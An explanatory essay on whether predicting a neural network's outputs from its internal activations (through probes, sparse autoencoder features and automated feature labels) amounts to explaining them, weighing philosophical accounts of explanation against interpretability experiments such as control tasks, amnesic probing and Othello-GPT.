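# Whether predicting a model's outputs from internal features counts as explaining them

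## Prediction, explanation and the parts of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of calculations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines those calculations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are close enough to the ones the developers want. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, can often tell from a network's internal numbers what the input was about, or predict the output. Whether this kind of success explains the network's behaviour or only predicts it is disputed.

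Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causal steps behind a neural network's outputs. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, its researchers know every number in the network exactly, can repeat any experiment with the same result, and can alter any part at any moment, yet they still do not know how the network performs its task. The dispute over whether prediction counts as explanation therefore does not come from a shortage of data. They compare a network that people treat purely as a source of answers to an oracle. An oracle's past record may be a reason to trust it, but its prophecies come with no reasons based on their subject matter. A researcher's forecast of a network's outputs can likewise come with no reasons based on how the network works.

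### Layers, activations, features and interventions

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It does this in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each word of the text. These numbers, called activations, change with the input. The model computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights stay the same for every input.

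A feature is a property that a network's activations encode, such as the text being in French or the last word naming a city. Individual numbers in an activation vector seldom correspond to such properties, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighting of the numbers in the vector. If x is the activation vector and v is a direction of length 1, the sum v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … measures how strongly the feature is present. Treating features as directions is a working assumption about how networks store information, and some features may not fit it.

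In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an activation to see how the output changes. In an ablation, the researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, or removes the direction of a unit vector v from an activation x by replacing x with x − (v·x)v. The later layers then run as usual. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from another input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher runs the sentence about Italy, stores an activation from a middle layer, then runs the sentence about France with the stored activation in place of the original. If the model now outputs "Rome", the output depends on something in that activation. If it still outputs "Paris", either the activation made no difference or another part of the network compensated for the change.

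### Two kinds of prediction

Researchers can use a model's activations to predict a property of the input. For example, they collect activations for many sentences, some French and some not, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language of the text. This doesn't show that the information affects the output, because the later layers may never use it.

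Researchers also try to predict a model's output from the list of features active on an input. This takes the model's behaviour into account, but the prediction can rely on features that don't affect the output. For example, a feature for legal text might nearly always be active together with a feature for formal tone, while only the tone feature affects the style of the reply. The legal feature would predict a formal reply very well, but ablating it would not change the style.

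### Two ways to add

For example, a table with 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, is enough to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The column method from primary school gives the same answers. If the numbers have tens digits a₁ and b₁ and units digits a₀ and b₀, the carry c is 1 when a₀ + b₀ is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the sum is a₀ + b₀ − 10c, and the part before it is a₁ + b₁ + c. For 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 85, the same as the table entry.

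The table and the column method predict sums equally well, since neither is ever wrong. But only the column method shows how a sum depends on its digits. The table's entries for 47 + 38 and 57 + 38 are unconnected, so a misprint in one doesn't affect the other. A pupil who uses the column method and believes that 7 + 8 is 14 will get the last digit wrong in all hundred sums where the first number ends in 7 and the second in 8. The same belief will lead to wrong answers for sums such as 71 + 82, where the 7 and the 8 are in the tens column. The column method also needs far less information than the table, only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for three-digit numbers, which the table doesn't cover.

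Compositional structure is the way a whole's meaning or output depends on its parts and how they combine. In the column method the parts are digits, and their positions matter, since 47 and 74 contain the same digits but give different sums when added to the same number. Similarly, "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" contain the same words, but one can be true when the other is false. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether a truth definition (a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true) must also reveal this structure.

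The table also contains the pattern, and a reader who compared enough entries could recover the column method from it. But the reader couldn't learn from the table how a particular adding machine works, because a machine that gives the right answer in all 10,000 cases may carry digits or look the answers up.

### Explanation as prediction after the fact

The view that a good enough prediction is already an explanation has a distinguished history. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises, the explanans, state general laws and particular circumstances, and whose conclusion, the explanandum, describes the event. The paper's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside it. The mercury then climbs as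 the heat reaches it, because it expands much more than glass does. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of expansion and conduction and a few facts about the thermometer.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them. The explanans must also be testable by experiment or observation, and its sentences must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

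None of the four conditions depends on whether the event has already happened. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that the same argument can serve as an explanation or a prediction, and that the difference is only "of a pragmatic character". The argument explains the event if we find the premises after learning that it happened, and predicts it if we have them beforehand. On this view, to understand why something happened is to see that, given the laws, one should have expected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes the essence of explanation, so understood, as "nomic expectability", a phrase it takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

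Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, later divided the thesis into two claims, that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction and that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. He defended the first claim but left the second open. A researcher who wants to count a successful prediction of a network's output as an explanation of it needs the second claim.

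### The barometer, the flagpole and the patient

*The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of Salmon's history of the subject, contains the best-known objections to that claim. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm. Even if the rule had no exceptions, the reading would not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Sailors before Newton could predict high tide from the moon's position and phase, but they could not explain the tides because they knew of no causal connection between the moon and the tides.

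Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is a harder case for the deductive-nomological model, because the law it uses is not in doubt. A pole of height h, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. Using the law that light travels in straight lines, we can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, but we can also derive the height from the length, through h = s tan θ. Both derivations meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet hardly anyone thinks that a pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Salmon also describes John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. This follows from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, even though the pills play no part in preventing his pregnancy.

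Hempel answered part of this difficulty. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles, and a doctor who sees them can predict the fever. Hempel granted that nobody would say the fever came because of the spots. He suggested that our reluctance may reflect a doubt about whether measles always follows the spots. If a doctor injected a little of the virus into the cheek, the spots might appear without the disease, and then the generalisation would not be a law. This answer would also work for the barometer, since someone could tamper with it and make it fall without a storm following. It doesn't work for the flagpole, because the same law lets us calculate the pole's height from its shadow as well as the shadow from the height.

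Michael Scriven raised the opposite objection, giving an explanation that could not have served as a prediction. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. When a patient develops paresis, we explain it by the earlier infection. Yet beforehand, the evidence favored predicting that the patient would not develop it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition is not enough to explain an outcome, just as buying a ticket does not explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. A full explanation would add whatever made this patient susceptible, and a doctor who knew that in advance could have predicted the disease.

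Salmon thought Scriven's case counted against the wider form of the thesis, which covers statistical explanations, but not against the deductive form, in which the conclusion must follow from the premises. The deductive form is the relevant one for neural networks, because the input and the weights fix the output completely, apart from the random draw by which a chatbot picks its next word. A full explanation of a network should therefore yield predictions. The problem is with predictions that rest on something like a barometer, which can predict a storm without explaining it.

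### Interventionist accounts

Much of the later work on explanation tries to identify what the barometer and shadow examples lack. James Woodward's answer is information about what would happen if we changed something. In *Explanation*, he holds that an explanation conveys how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, so that changing a factor changes the outcome. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but altering the shadow by moving the light leaves the pole as it was. If Jones stops taking the pills, nothing will happen. The manipulation need not be one that anybody can carry out, as long as the relationship correctly describes what would happen if someone did (Woodward 2000).

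Hempel had considered a version of this idea and was unconvinced. People accept that a pendulum's length explains its period, but not that the period explains the length, perhaps because we can set the length at will and so control the period. Hempel objected that we can also set the period at will, by adjusting the length. Woodward's flagpole example suggests a reply, which is to consider ways of changing the period without adjusting the length. If we move the pendulum somewhere with weaker gravity, it swings more slowly, but its length stays the same.

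Woodward's account also makes laws less important. "My knee hit the desk and the inkwell tipped over" explains the spill without citing any law, because we learn that the ink would not have spilled without the knock. A derivation from laws explains an outcome only if it also shows how the outcome would have differed had things been different.

In the addition example, this test only partly separates the table from the column method. With the table, one can look up what the sum would be if a digit were different, but not what it would be if someone suppressed the carry, because the table contains no carry. With the column method, one can work out that 47 + 38 would then come out as 75. Similarly, a list of what a network does on every possible input would not show the effects of changing its intermediate activations. Only interventions on those activations could show them.

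A further difficulty is the level of detail. In *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) describes the questions that matter on Woodward's account as "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Franklin-Hall asks whether the account can show that high-level explanations are sometimes better than fine-grained physical ones, and finds that early versions apparently cannot. The problem is acute for a neural network, because its complete list of weights is enough to compute the result of any intervention, yet a researcher who has that list may not understand the network at all.

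### Mechanistic accounts

In Salmon's causal-mechanical model, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and collisions that produced it. A genuine causal process can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, whereas a dent made in a moving shadow by briefly disturbing the light disappears at once. Woodward reports Christopher Hitchcock's objection that when one billiard ball sets another in motion, it may transfer blue chalk as well as momentum. A causal process carries both marks, but only the momentum explains where the second ball goes.

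Philosophers who study the life sciences, among them William Bechtel and Carl Craver, use "mechanism" in a richer sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), they think of a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised interactions produce an effect. They ask more of an explanation than Woodward does, because it has to name the parts and the steps between start and finish. We may learn from a clinical trial that a drug causes recovery, and so what would happen if we withheld it, without learning the drug's mechanism of action.

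Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but not the molecular details of how they open and close. Craver regards it as a "mechanism sketch", an incomplete explanation. His critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation. Woodward's example of a gas expanding into a larger container supports them. A history of all 6 × 10²³ molecules would omit the most important fact about the final pressure, which is that almost any other set of molecular paths would have produced the same pressure.

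In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose studying neural networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers would break the network's behaviour down into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and then reconstruct the system from those parts. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential region of the picture would correctly point to the label, but it would not explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Research from 2021 helped explain this by showing that some units inside CLIP respond to both pictures and written words. This finding makes it possible to predict how the model will respond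 to untested labels.

### Unificationist accounts

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher kept Hempel's idea that explanations are derivations, but added that explanations, taken together, should derive as many different facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. The patterns must also be strict enough that not just any argument fits them. Newton's theory is the standard example of success because it covers both falling apples and orbiting planets. Kitcher used this account to show why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they came about, whether or not they cast shadows. Deriving sizes from shadows would add a second pattern without letting us derive any new facts.

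Here the column method wins outright. A single pattern covers all 10,000 sums, where the table treats each as a fact of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count unification among the virtues of an explanation in interpretability and give it a formula. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, it is the expected value of

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

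which is zero when E treats the observations as unrelated and grows as E ties them together. The addition example shows a limit of this measure. The table and the column method both give every correct sum a probability of 1, so both score zero. What separates them is length, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list under simplicity.

Woodward doubts that unification can replace causation in a theory of explanation. In Newtonian mechanics, one can use the same laws and pattern of argument to calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. The two calculations are equally unified, but only the one that runs forwards in time seems to explain anything. He also notes that science is full of economical descriptions that explain little. A statistician who knows how strongly each of n intelligence tests correlates with one common factor can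 derive the n(n − 1)/2 correlations between pairs of tests without knowing what causes anybody's score.

Machines give another reason for caution. If an adding machine looks up its answers in a table, the column method still unifies its outputs and explains why the sums are what they are, but it does not describe anything the machine does.

### Marr's three levels

In work published in 1982, David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical process that carries out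 those steps.

In the adding machine, the table and the column method both perform addition, so they are identical at the computational level and differ only at the algorithmic level. At the implementation level, either procedure could be carried out with pencil marks, brass wheels or silicon. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, down to the last multiplication. By predicting its outputs, they learn about the computational level, or at least about which function the network computes, but they know least about the algorithmic level.

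Ayonrinde and Jaburi place their standard for a good explanation at the algorithmic level. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it matches the model's outputs. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its values for each intermediate step also match the model's activations at the corresponding layer. Suppose a network adds correctly and someone proposes that it uses the column method. The proposal implies that some intermediate activation encodes the carry, with one value for 47 + 38 and another for 41 + 38. If no activation does, the proposal is wrong about the network, even though it predicts all 10,000 answers.

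## What an accurate probe shows

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the labels and the data as well as on the model. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how much of a high score is due to the model, and whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### How a linear probe works

A researcher trains a probe on one layer's activations, each paired with the correct label, such as a word's part of speech. A linear probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant. If h is the activation, wₖ the list of weights for label k and bₖ its constant, the score is zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. The softmax formula then turns the scores for all K labels into probabilities:

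P(label k | h) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

If the scores for noun, verb and adjective are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constants but leaves the model unchanged. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label for each example. Here the loss is 0.41 if the word is a noun and 2.41 if it is an adjective.

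The researcher then scores the probe on inputs not used in training. The score is usually accuracy for labels and R² for quantities, where R² is the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the activation and the label. It can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, but it can also do more of the computation itself.

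### Probes that learn the task

With enough training examples, a flexible probe can learn to label words by part of speech from any activations that reveal which word is which. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using English text and 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

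Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, 950 of which also appeared in the training text. A probe that has memorised every random tag gets those 950 right and might guess 5 of the other 50 correctly, for a control accuracy of 95.5 per cent. If it scores 97 per cent on the real tags, its selectivity is only 1.5 points, and memorising could account for nearly all of its success. Another probe might score 96 per cent on the real tags but 66 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity of 30 points suggests that the activations themselves group words by part of speech.

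Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 on the real tags but 92.8 on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on the real tags. The larger probe often wrongly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because the probe itself had combined signs of a plural with signs of a name.

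Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes on that layer rely on this.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks on the grounds that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalised for it. They add that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives it one tag everywhere. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, making it appear the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.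 The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain anything that helps with random labels.

Researchers still use probes, often with controls suited to the study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B's activations and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B's, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

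### Information already in the input

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic problem. They define what an activation R tells us about a label T as the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is our uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a sentence S can add information about the label, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). A layer's activations are the result of such a calculation. Moreover, two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work back from the activations to the sentence. The two quantities are then equal, and a perfect probe would do equally well on every layer and on the raw text. It would tell us about English but not about the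 model.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" tested a multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, while fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT therefore removed 0.16 bits more than fastText, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty, and it beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested.

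The usual reply is that it matters how easily the information can be extracted. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may reveal whether information is in a form that later layers could readily use, though they knew of hardly any attempts to measure this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A thousand evenly split yes-or-no labels would take 1,000 bits if the activations were no help. If a single direction separates the two groups, Alice can send a short description of that direction and a few corrections. A complicated rule takes more bits to send, even if it is just as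 accurate.

The inequality also sets a ceiling on any probe's score, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines this ceiling with a floor. The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best R² from all of it. Garg's adjusted score is

U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

so a probe that only matches the simple inputs scores 0. Garg applied this kind of comparison to four well-known studies that had used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the state of a game board, the truth of statements and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

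### Information the model does not use

Even easily extracted information may play no part in what the model does. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several fields, makes the same point about brains. If one brain area contains information in a convenient form but does not pass it on, that information does not help explain behaviour.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's activations to see whether its predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. As a check, they removed the same number of random directions. The unaltered model got about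 94 per cent of words right, because in this experiment the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
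| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe of BERT could find where phrases start far more accurately than chance, but when Elazar and colleagues removed that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell by less than one percentage point. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. Across six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property was only about 0.09, though six is a small sample.

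The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm. The evidence for broad part of speech is better, because removing an equal number of dimensions at random did little damage. When Elazar and colleagues restored the part-of-speech labels and retrained the final step, accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent, so losing those labels was enough to explain the damage.

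### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) argues that a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a model's activations represent a property. Harding gives three conditions for representation, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, and a test for each.

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A probe that does well on new inputs shows this.
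- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task. If a researcher reduces the information and leaves everything else as it was, the model's output should get worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can get the property wrong. If it does, correcting it should improve the output.

The condition of use applies Woodward's idea of explanation to activations, because it concerns what would happen if they were different. It is hard to test properly, since nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding's solution is to train several accurate probes as stand-ins for the later layers. A good ablation should make all of these probes' predictions about the property less certain but barely change other probes' predictions about other properties.

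Amnesic probing only approximates this. It removes what linear probes can find, but Harding notes that a nonlinear probe may still recover the property afterwards. A model that performs as well as before may therefore still be using the information. The removal can also disturb other properties that share the same directions, so a drop in performance may come from losing one of those instead.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could test this by editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable.

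Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt all three conditions, but Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third. A driver who stays on the highways will do just as well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right, so errors in a representation need not cause failure. This is a problem for Harding's test, because correcting the side streets would not improve the driver's performance. It is less of a problem for the condition itself, because the map contains errors and the condition only requires that they be possible.

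Yetman instead requires that the system can use the information, that using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and that the activation plays a causal role in that behaviour. These requirements still exclude information that plays no part in the behaviour. Similarly, a map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to find their way.

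### The Othello experiments

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the colours of discs across the board. The model was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million random games, with no rules and no board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues trained it again, leaving out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On the full set of games, still only 0.02 per cent of its top choices were illegal, which Yetman takes as strong evidence that the model does not rely on a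 look-up table.

Li and colleagues used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was wrong on 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent on the untrained network. This comparison removes much of the worry that the nonlinear probe had learned the task itself, because the same kind of probe could not predict the board accurately from an untrained network's activations.

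In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that a linear probe was enough if each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, the probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, and the same direction stands for black on one turn and white on the next.

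To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, just by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation at each layer.

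These results meet Harding's three conditions fairly well. The probes show that the activations carry information about the board, and the edits show that the model uses it. The edits also show that the model can misrepresent the board, because its moves follow the false board encoded in the edited activations. Harding's full test would also correct mistakes that the model makes on its own. An edit should leave the rest of the encoded board unchanged, and the low error rates suggest that it mostly did, since the legal moves depend on many other squares.

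Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in a row, because later layers partly undid a change made at only one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers read from and write to, so changing the board may require edits in more than one place. The board doesn't account for everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board. They suggested that it also uses simpler shortcuts, although editing the board late in the game still changed its moves. The edits also don't show how the model gets from the colours of the discs to a list of legal moves.

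Later work extended the experiments to other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models trained on several versions of the rules at once. A probe trained on one version could be used to edit the model's representation of the board in another almost as well as a probe trained on that other version, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

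### Probes on new kinds of data

Language models have to handle much more varied input than Othello models do. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were correct. They kept the amount of training data constant while making the data less and less like the test data. A probe scored 1 for a perfect ranking of answers, 0 for a ranking no better than chance, and below 0 for one worse than chance. The table gives the results for a simple probe on a middle layer of Llama. The last row uses only the probability Llama assigned to its answer, without a probe.

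| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many datasets, but not the test one | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, almost no probe beat the model's own probability once the data changed. On long answers, neither that probability nor most probes tested outside their own dataset did better than chance. A more elaborate probe matched the simple one on familiar short answers, at 0.63, but fell to −0.36 in the last setting, so a good score on familiar data did not indicate which probe would still work on other data. The size of the drop also depends on how one grades the answers. With another language model as the judge, the simple probe kept 66 per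 cent of its short-answer score in the last setting, compared with 51 per cent under the standard measure.

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still do well on each kind of data when trained on it. The activations therefore still contained the information, but its relation to correctness differed between datasets. This counts against the idea that a probe trained on one dataset has found a single direction for correctness that the model uses everywhere.

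Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied writing style, medical specialty and dataset separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. The direction that separated true from false statements was largely stable within medicine but failed on some changes of dataset, and question format did not explain why. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations, which is a practical problem even for developers who want probes only as detectors.

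A lower score on new data does not always mean that the model encodes the property less well. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, which required inferring how much the true effects differed between studies. When the data changed, a probe's R² for one of the quantities needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The adjusted score was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. The R² fell because the new data contained less information about the quantity. This can't fully explain the failures Stacey and colleagues found, because new probes could still extract the information in those cases.

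## What a list of features shows

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property in advance and label examples of it, but a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. This second neural network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers work out afterwards what the features stand for. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers running a sparse autoencoder alongside a language model and logging the active features at every word. A researcher might be able to use such a log to predict the model's replies well without learning how the model produces them.

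### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode more features than their activations have dimensions, so the individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, seldom match single features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. For an activation x, it computes a strength zⱼ for each of its m features, then adds up the features' directions dⱼ in proportion to their strengths:

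z = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets W, c, b and the directions, and m is typically 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions in x. The loss, averaged over many activations, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Neither term depends on what the network's later layers do with x.

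In 2024 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 features were active at a time. Chalmers lists features for Rwanda, Rosalind Franklin, sadness and the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting.

### How researchers label features and score the labels

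With so many features, researchers use a language model to label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure for 200 features from each autoencoder. They collected up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated each feature and had GPT-4o-mini describe what the passages had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received this label and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5.

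*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method, called simulation, that takes more computation. A language model uses the feature's label to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

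Both methods judge an explanation by its predictive accuracy, meaning how well a label lets another model tell, from the text alone, when the feature fires. They don't measure how the earlier layers compute the feature or what the later layers do with it. A label could therefore score perfectly even if its feature had no effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some features of sparse autoencoders have little effect on the model's performance.

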